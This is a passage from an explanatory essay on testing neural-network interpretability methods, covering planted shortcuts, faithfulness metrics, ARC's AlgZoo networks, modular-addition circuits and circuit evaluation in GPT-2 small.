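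None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, but its results depended heavily on the type of alteration. On average, it placed 69% of the credit in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered, so a map could mislead people about why the network had given a negative answer.

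They also gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network labelled over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The share may be this low because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the weight on a noun may partly reflect the article in front of it. Even if so, the weights aren't a usable guide to which words matter.

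Models with a built-in explanation did better. These models first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. Nearly all of them selected articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, some models also selected articles from the other half.

### Knowing what to look for

Zhou and colleagues knew where the watermark was, but someone checking a hospital's network for shortcuts usually doesn't know what the shortcut might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what difference not knowing makes in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

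In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, after adding a hospital tag to every image from one age group as a shortcut to the answer. For other networks, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images from other age groups and counted how often the prediction switched to the age group trained with that shortcut. They classed a network as defective if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

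They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. The scores below measure visual similarity, with 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the tag, image has the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network uses the blur, image has the blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
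| Network ignores the tag, image has the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps show the tag fairly well and the blur hardly at all. But they also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. On a similar task with dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that used it (0.71). So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses a shortcut, even for someone who suspects one.

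Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. A method called TCAV has a similar weakness because its user must choose which concepts to test. The user collects examples of a concept, such as images with tags, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to the corresponding direction in the network's activations. TCAV detected the tag when the researchers tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for defective and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable.

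They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of the most influential training images, the median was 3 among people who had not heard about possible shortcuts. Among people who had, the median was 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other methods. The explanations therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who had heard about possible shortcuts and had TCAV tended to reject the classifier. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from defective and normal networks in a different way and argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts.

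### Transformers with a known algorithm

A watermark fixes which part of the input a network has to use, but researchers who study circuits also need to know the steps that follow. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Anyone can then check whether a circuit-finding method recovers the program's steps from the weights.

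Compiled weights can look quite different from trained weights. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms, most of them generated with Tracr. During training, it swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network unless the output changes as it would in the algorithm. It also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit.

One method tested on these models, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It found the true circuits substantially better than an older method, subnetwork probing. A faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did about as well as ACDC, with no statistically significant difference. Each of these models carries out only one algorithm, while a language model has to do many things at once to predict the next word.

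### From planted reasons to learned ones

Experimenters can only plant reasons that someone can describe, and most planted reasons are simple. A watermark sits in one place and predicts the label by itself, but a network trained on retinal images might combine hundreds of weak cues. When Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, both the bird and the watermark were informative, so there was no single correct way to divide the credit between them. They could only calculate a range, and many of the attributions fell outside it.

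*AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic data and networks, concedes that such settings may look primitive next to real ones, but says they are useful for testing methods before use. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on its small models will not give faithful results on the best language models. That is a reasonable presumption, though a method could also fail because of something peculiar to specially built networks. Success in these tests is weaker evidence about real networks, because they may have reasons of a kind that nobody has planted.

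Zhou and colleagues recommend a test with planted features before explaining the real model. For the retinal network, this could mean adding a faint mark to photographs with random labels, training a network of the same design, and checking whether the heatmap shows the mark. If it doesn't, the heatmaps for the real network are weak evidence. If it does, the heatmaps for the real network may still fail to show a difference in the width of the blood vessels.

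### Scoring explanations when nothing was planted

For an ordinary network, researchers can only compare an explanation with the network's outputs. One common score is fidelity, or how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network itself scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78.

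The surrogate could not do better than the direct linear model on the data used to fit them, because the direct model is by definition the best linear fit to the costs. The size of the gap is more surprising. If both models had been fitted to the same large dataset, these figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's own score from 0.87 to about 0.98. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from quirks of this experiment.

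In Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices, the surrogate matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, at roughly 0.65. Yet its price predictions were worse than the network's in the middle-income areas and better in the high-income ones. A surrogate can thus describe a network's outputs well without capturing what makes the network accurate.

Three other measures, two of them erasure tests with a numerical score, change the input to test an attribution or the set of features it ranks highest:

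- **Sufficiency** is the drop in the output when only the highest-ranked features remain. A small drop is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when those features are removed and the rest remain. A large drop is better.
- **Infidelity** treats the attribution as a forecast of what happens when features change. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the actual change, so a low value is better.

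*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model for which a different explanation scores best on each measure. The model has four features, A to D, and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing only A lowers the output by 12, removing only B by 3, only C by 2, and only D by 1. With just two features present, the output is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

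| Credit to A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B contribute almost nothing without C and D, so keeping only A and B lowers the output from 20 to 1. This makes the top row the worst of the three explanations on sufficiency. For the same reason, removing C and D lowers the output the most, which makes the bottom row the best on comprehensiveness.

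If each feature added a fixed number of points, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always agree, because removing two features would lose the same points that keeping only those two would retain. They can disagree here because the features interact. Learning more about the model would not settle which explanation is most faithful, since the example already gives every output the measures use.

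Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims. Someone who highlights two words may mean that the answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The measure should suit what people will use the explanation for. Adebayo, in *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, says that post-hoc explanations of large networks with standard training are unfaithful, but defines a faithful score as one that indicates how much the output changes when the feature is removed. An explanation could fail that test and still identify features that are enough to produce the answer.

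Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices in which American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. If the lender had recorded the use of credit incorrectly, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason would. But the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail under an OR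 rule, where either of two problems is enough for the penalty.

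## Small networks taken apart completely

Measures such as sufficiency and infidelity compare an explanation with a network's outputs. If a network is small enough, researchers can instead follow each number through every weight, which sometimes gives them a complete explanation of its correct answers.

### A network with two neurons

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released a collection of tiny trained networks for other researchers to explain. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduces them, also describes a network that ARC built by hand to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The sequence has only two numbers, at positions 0 and 1, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

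The network is recurrent, which means that it takes in one number at a time and updates a hidden state after each. The hidden state consists of two neurons with values p and q, which both start at 0. When the next number is x, they change to

new p = max(0, x − p + q)

new q = max(0, −x + p − q)

After the last number, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each position and picks the position with the higher score. The logit is p − q for position 0 and q − p for position 1.

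Suppose the input is (3, 5). After the first number, the hidden state is (3, 0), because q cannot go below zero. After the second, p is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and q is 0 because −5 + 3 − 0 = −2 is negative. The hidden state is now (2, 0) and the logits are (2, −2), so the network picks position 0, which holds the 3.

The same steps work for any two unequal numbers. After the first number, x₀, p equals max(0, x₀) and q equals max(0, −x₀), so p − q equals x₀ even when x₀ is negative. The next update makes p equal to max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q equal to max(0, x₀ − x₁). The logits are therefore x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, and the first is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number. One neuron would not be enough, because it would turn both −4 and −1 into 0.

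This explanation shows that the network uses the difference between the two numbers and why that difference gives the correct answer. It also covers inputs that nobody has tried. For example, adding 10 to both numbers leaves the logits unchanged.

### The trained version

ARC arrived at this design by studying a trained network with the same layout. That network has 10 parameters, all of them weights, and picks the wrong position for about 1 in 13,000 pairs of numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on zero.

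After a rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged, the trained weights have the same signs as the hand-built ones but less tidy values. The logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0 is a·x₀ − b·x₁, where a and b are positive. Both are always 2 in the hand-built network, but in the trained one their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane the input falls in.

In four of these regions, a and b can differ without causing a mistake. In the other two, which contain the pairs of nearly equal inputs, the network is always right only if a equals b. Training made a and b equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can make mistakes only when the two inputs differ by less than about 0.05%. The geometry of the wedges gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

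### ARC's standard for an explanation

ARC calls this calculation a mechanistic estimate, meaning that it deduces the network's accuracy from its weights. ARC holds that explaining why a trained network does well amounts to producing such an estimate. Running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers also gives an estimate, but by generalising from examples. Mechanistic estimates can be poor. For a network that picks one of ten positions, "10%" counts as a mechanistic estimate, although it makes no use of the weights.

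ARC judges these estimates partly by comparing their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to match.

The other is surprise accounting, which adds up how much of the result still looks like luck. A check that had an even chance of coming out as it did adds one bit of surprise. A match to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the actual accuracy adds more. ARC counts 40 bits in total, with 14 for the signs of the weights and for whether four of them are larger than 1, 4 for which of a and b is larger in four regions, and 22 for the two near-matches.

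ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which measures how narrowly training had to choose among possible weights. ARC thinks 40 plausibly matches that number, since training probably had to bring a and b very close together. But it does not calculate the bits of optimisation, so even for this network, the claim of full understanding is partly a judgement.

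The word "mechanistic" is not precise either. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC has no clear definition of it. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to parts of a network too, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, one can't assume that they do so in general.

According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the goal is an algorithm that takes the explanation as input and produces the estimate, whereas most other interpretability work aims to give people a partial understanding. An explanation could therefore meet ARC's standard even if no one can read it, and without giving a scientist the kind of understanding that Beisbart describes.

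### From 10 parameters to 432

ARC studied three trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

Going through the regions one by one works for the smallest network, but the number of regions grows exponentially as sequences get longer. A list of them would soon contain far more bits of surprise than the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and the analysis again led ARC to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

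The 432-parameter network is too deep for that approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, one neuron takes values of about 0, 3 and 5, and the other about 3, 2 and 0. The first holds the previous maximum and the second holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it, so they add up to the current maximum. Other neurons use the maximum of all the numbers except a particular one. This is useful because when the largest number is the one left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

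ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. But that network needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has 16. ARC could not match most of those 16 to the hand-built ones. ARC's descriptions are also approximations, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. So ARC knows a good way to do the task, but not how the trained network does it.

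ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as efficiently as sampling does. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader described four of the neurons with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activations it describes, but the reader had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons.

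A second reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy. Keane described the hidden state as moving along a spiral as the sequence goes on, with the output weights converting its angle into a position. A smaller shift separates sequences where the largest number comes before the second-largest from those where it comes after. The post's author asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then posted a more mathematical analysis, but was unsure whether it was what the author had asked for.

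Nobody appears to have published a solution as of early December 2026. ARC has made progress on a different problem, untrained networks with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that carries an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It relies on random weights, because training can create patterns that the approximation ignores.

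*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match any other kind, given a record of how training produced the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play a game. The paper's own method is for random networks, as is the contest ARC announced in June 2026 to improve on it, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's partner AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

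### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a much larger network, but by a less demanding standard. Judging by its dimensions, the network, a transformer, has over 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the one ARC failed to explain. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

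They found that the network does something similar with angles:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113, and the network mainly uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two inputs with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
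3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies, with a weight for each, to get the logit of c.

For the correct answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1, its highest possible value. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. But at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99, so its total is well below the correct answer's when the network adds the cosines together.

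The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues then used ablation to test whether the network depends on the formula's five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer, a short formula in a single frequency describes the activation well, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

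At first the network memorised its training data, which contained 30% of all pairs. During this period, removing the five frequencies did little damage to its answers on those pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, removing them did more and more damage. The reason for the correct answers on the training pairs was changing, but the ordinary loss barely moved on either the training pairs or the new ones. The network began to answer new pairs correctly only afterwards, as the memorised solution faded.

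### A different algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention weights to be equal for both numbers. This network also placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

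The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 10 and 3, and of 5 and 8 all lie on the same straight line through the centre, and each pair adds up to 1 o'clock. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This avoids multiplying the inputs together, which is hard without adjustable attention.

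For one circle, the logits of the two algorithms are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers get closer to opposite sides of the circle. If they are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only its main circle and 91.4% of the time with three circles.

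Someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two networks apart. Their logits differ, however, because in the Pizza network the logit of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. For single circles taken from that network, the Pizza formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much the attention could adjust, from not at all to fully. As it became more adjustable, networks of a given width switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every test answer right arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only about 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing those networks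 to later work.

A network can also look more complicated than it is. Networks that multiply numbers and take the remainder seemed to use every frequency at once, which researchers took as a sign of a less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from analyzing the networks with frequencies suited to addition, and that the networks use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves 5. Ordering the numbers by their exponents reveals the same kind of clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm that covers the different circuits for addition. Whether two networks have the same reason for an answer therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

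### Turning an explanation into a proof

The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can measure its accuracy by trying them all, without any explanation of how the network works. This is impractical for larger sets of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an explanation can replace exhaustive testing.

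Researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets slightly more attention than the three 39s combined, so the network should return 40.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid running most of those inputs. For instance, if the order of the numbers barely matters, a proof can treat many inputs as one case and assume the least favourable order.

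| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid most combinations | 70.2% | About 2 million |

Gross and colleagues describe these proofs as a pessimistic form of ablation. The proof has to set everything the explanation doesn't cover to the most harmful value, so an incomplete explanation weakens the guarantee even though the network is no less accurate. In their experiments, proofs based on a more faithful explanation tended to give better guarantees. The strength of the guarantee is therefore a practical measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

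The main obstacle is small irregularities in the weights that look like noise, called structureless error. In practice these errors may largely cancel out, but a proof must allow for them all adding up in the same direction unless that can be ruled out. Over several components, the guarantee can shrink to nothing. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million.

ARC avoids this problem in its estimates by treating errors as independent unless there is a reason not to. Wu (2024) applied this approach in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* to a network that also finds the largest of several numbers. However, such an estimate has no guarantee and can be badly wrong if the errors are in fact correlated.

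### Several explanations of one network

Clock and Pizza networks produce their outputs for different reasons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the standard tests can single out one explanation for a single network. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

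They tried both of the usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs by itself, then work out what its parts do. Many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and each circuit they examined had several possible interpretations, partly because the interpreter chooses which activations stand for 0 and which for 1. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

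The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR could be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Researchers test for an algorithm by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network.

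A network can contain several perfect circuits, just as a job and a guarantor can each be sufficient under a rule that accepts either. Finding one circuit therefore doesn't show that the network depends on it. Two incompatible algorithms that pass the same test are a bigger problem, because if there is a single correct account of the network's steps, at least one of the algorithms must misdescribe them.

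Méloux and colleagues don't insist that there must be a unique explanation. An explanation might be good enough if it predicts what the network will do, or if it lets people change the network's behaviour as intended. Anyone who wants a unique explanation needs stricter tests, or several kinds of test together. The existing tests still rule out a lot. In Nanda's network, ablation excluded memorisation as the explanation of the final answers, and Zhong's formulas distinguished two algorithms that could easily have been mistaken for one.

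It is unclear whether larger networks allow more explanations or fewer. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, and a task with more inputs would provide many more. But a larger network also has far more circuits, too many for anyone to check, so a researcher who finds a good one usually won't know how many others would work equally well.

### What carries over to larger networks

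An explanation of one network may not hold for a similar one, since changing the attention was enough to make a network learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm.

ARC considers a full understanding of AlgZoo's tiny networks practically a prerequisite for a full understanding of large language models, since those models can easily do the same tasks. That seems right for full understanding in ARC's sense, but partial explanations may be easier to get and still be useful. Researchers have described circuits in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without meeting ARC's standard, and many now aim for explanations that are good enough for some practical purpose. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. ARC's difficulties don't refute this, because ARC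 had a good idea of what several neurons in the 432-parameter network did and still could not derive the network's accuracy.

This kind of analysis may also take less labour in future. Nanda and colleagues did much of theirs by hand, but Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks. Their method turned what the networks had learned into short Python programs, and it worked for 32 of 62 simple tasks.

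Each of these tasks has a correct answer that can be defined in a sentence, such as "the smaller number" or "the remainder of the sum". Researchers could therefore recognise a correct algorithm when they found one, and prove that it gives the right answers. Nobody can define a man's retina in terms of pixels, so even a complete account of the retinal network's steps would not let researchers prove that its answers are right.

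## Circuits in language models

A language model does many tasks with one set of weights, so nobody can write down a single rule it ought to follow, the way ARC could for finding the second-largest number. Researchers instead pick one narrow task with an obvious right answer and look for the circuit that does it. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head copies information from earlier words to later ones, and the same head may do different things in different kinds of text.

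### Who receives the gift?

One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification, or working out who receives something. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right next word is "Sara". GPT-2 small gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and researchers compare the logits of the two names. Repetition identifies the recipient, which is always the name that appears only once. The order of the names doesn't help, because the recipient comes first in some prompts and second in others.

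In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, describe what its parts do:

- Nine heads in the first seven layers register that "Courtney" has appeared before.
- Four "S-inhibition" heads use that information at the end of the prompt to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
- Three "name mover" heads attend to the names and raise the logit of the one they attend to most, normally "Sara".
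- Two heads do the opposite and lower a name's logit. Eight backup heads copy names if someone ablates the name movers.

Removing a name mover head may change the answer very little even though the model was using it, because backup heads can take over its role. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a component was unused.

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep it and ablate the rest:

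1. Choose the parts to keep. Here they are 26 heads, each at a particular position in the prompt.
2. Run the model on similar prompts with three different names, for example one in which Anna gives the bone. No name repeats, so the clue is missing. Record the activations.
3. Run the original prompt, but replace the activity of the parts outside the circuit with the recorded values. Mean ablation uses an average over many of the three-name prompts, and resample ablation uses the values from one of them.
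4. Compare the result with the output of the whole model.

A common score for the comparison is

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m_M − m_0)

where m is the average lead of the right name over the other name, in logits. The subscript C stands for the circuit, M for the whole model, and 0 for a version with no circuit left in it. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right name as strongly as the model does. The 26-head circuit scores 0.956 with mean ablation.

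Programs such as ACDC can also search for circuits. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on every connection. Zhang and colleagues set all three to reproduce the model's next-word probabilities, whether or not the model was right. This should help the methods find the model's own reasons instead of just any way of doing the task.

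### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 test prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. A one-line program that returns whichever name appears once gets every prompt right, so it agrees with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of them without using attention heads.

Reproducing a model's correct answers is weak evidence that someone has found the model's reasons, because every method that works gives the right answer. Mistakes vary much more from method to method, so reproducing the model's mistakes is stronger evidence. Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes for the same reason.

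Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts that the model answered correctly and on those it got wrong. On the second group, a circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer. These are the results with mean ablation:

| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
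| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so tossing a coin would reproduce about half of GPT-2 small's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer, giving the right answer on most of the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit often fails to reproduce the model's errors because those errors are close calls. If the logits of the two names are nearly equal, any small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. The researchers paired each error with a correct answer that was about equally close. The hand-found circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of these correct answers, but on only 14.8% of the errors. On this task, a gap remained for every circuit and type of ablation they tried.

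On other tasks, close calls explain more of the gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers and on errors. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, agreed with the model on 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors. But it agreed on only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors, so agreement was no longer lower on errors. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after the same comparison at three of the circuit sizes.

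The gap also depends on the type of ablation. With resample ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduced 40.6% of GPT-2 small's errors, though its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. In a task of completing a Python function's documentation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%). A gap can also shrink because a circuit gets worse. For the hand-found circuit on the Python task, changing from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because the circuit stopped reproducing correct answers.

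The small number of errors in the search examples may partly explain why the search methods miss errors, but it can't be the whole explanation. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find one of the Gemma circuits, yet with 1% of the connections, that circuit agreed with the full model on 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. In an ACDC search on GPT-2 small, giving errors half of the total weight raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

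### What the published circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the hand-found circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at a single position, and chose 63. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 prompts not used in the search, including 225 that GPT-2 small got wrong.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.2% |
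| Original, with its output tilted towards the repeated name | 20.4% |
| Original plus comparable random additions | 17.3–41.3% |
| Original plus the 63 chosen additions | 75.1% |

Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The tilted circuit lost about as many correct answers but gained far fewer errors, so the improvement does not come from a general tendency towards wrong answers. On another 5,200 prompts, the loss of correct answers was 0.85 points, about twice as large and more than the half point they had decided to tolerate.

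With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 more of GPT-2 small's errors than the original circuit did, and Zhang and colleagues traced how. One influence on such errors, like completing the sentence about the bone with "Courtney", is the object being given. The researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with what those heads would have taken from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases, but in 68 of those it did not if they held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values. So the object affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name, at least on some prompts, though nobody knows which property of the object matters.

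They found a second route through the first layer, where five of the added heads change how the model represents the recipient's name. The name movers then attend less to that name. Restoring that change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

This does not refute the original circuit, since the model does seem to detect the repeated name and avoid it. But someone who had read only the published account would not guess that "bone" affected the answer. The object presumably also influences the model on many prompts it gets right, without changing the answer, so the published account of those correct answers is incomplete too.

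The larger circuit has 89 heads at particular positions instead of 26, and it still fails to reproduce a quarter of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could match the model's mistakes through a different mechanism.

### Different settings, different circuits

Searching for a circuit involves many choices, often with no agreed right answer. Méloux and colleagues had shown that even a tiny network can contain several perfect circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much this matters to someone who needs a single account of a model, for example to meet the European Union's documentation rules.

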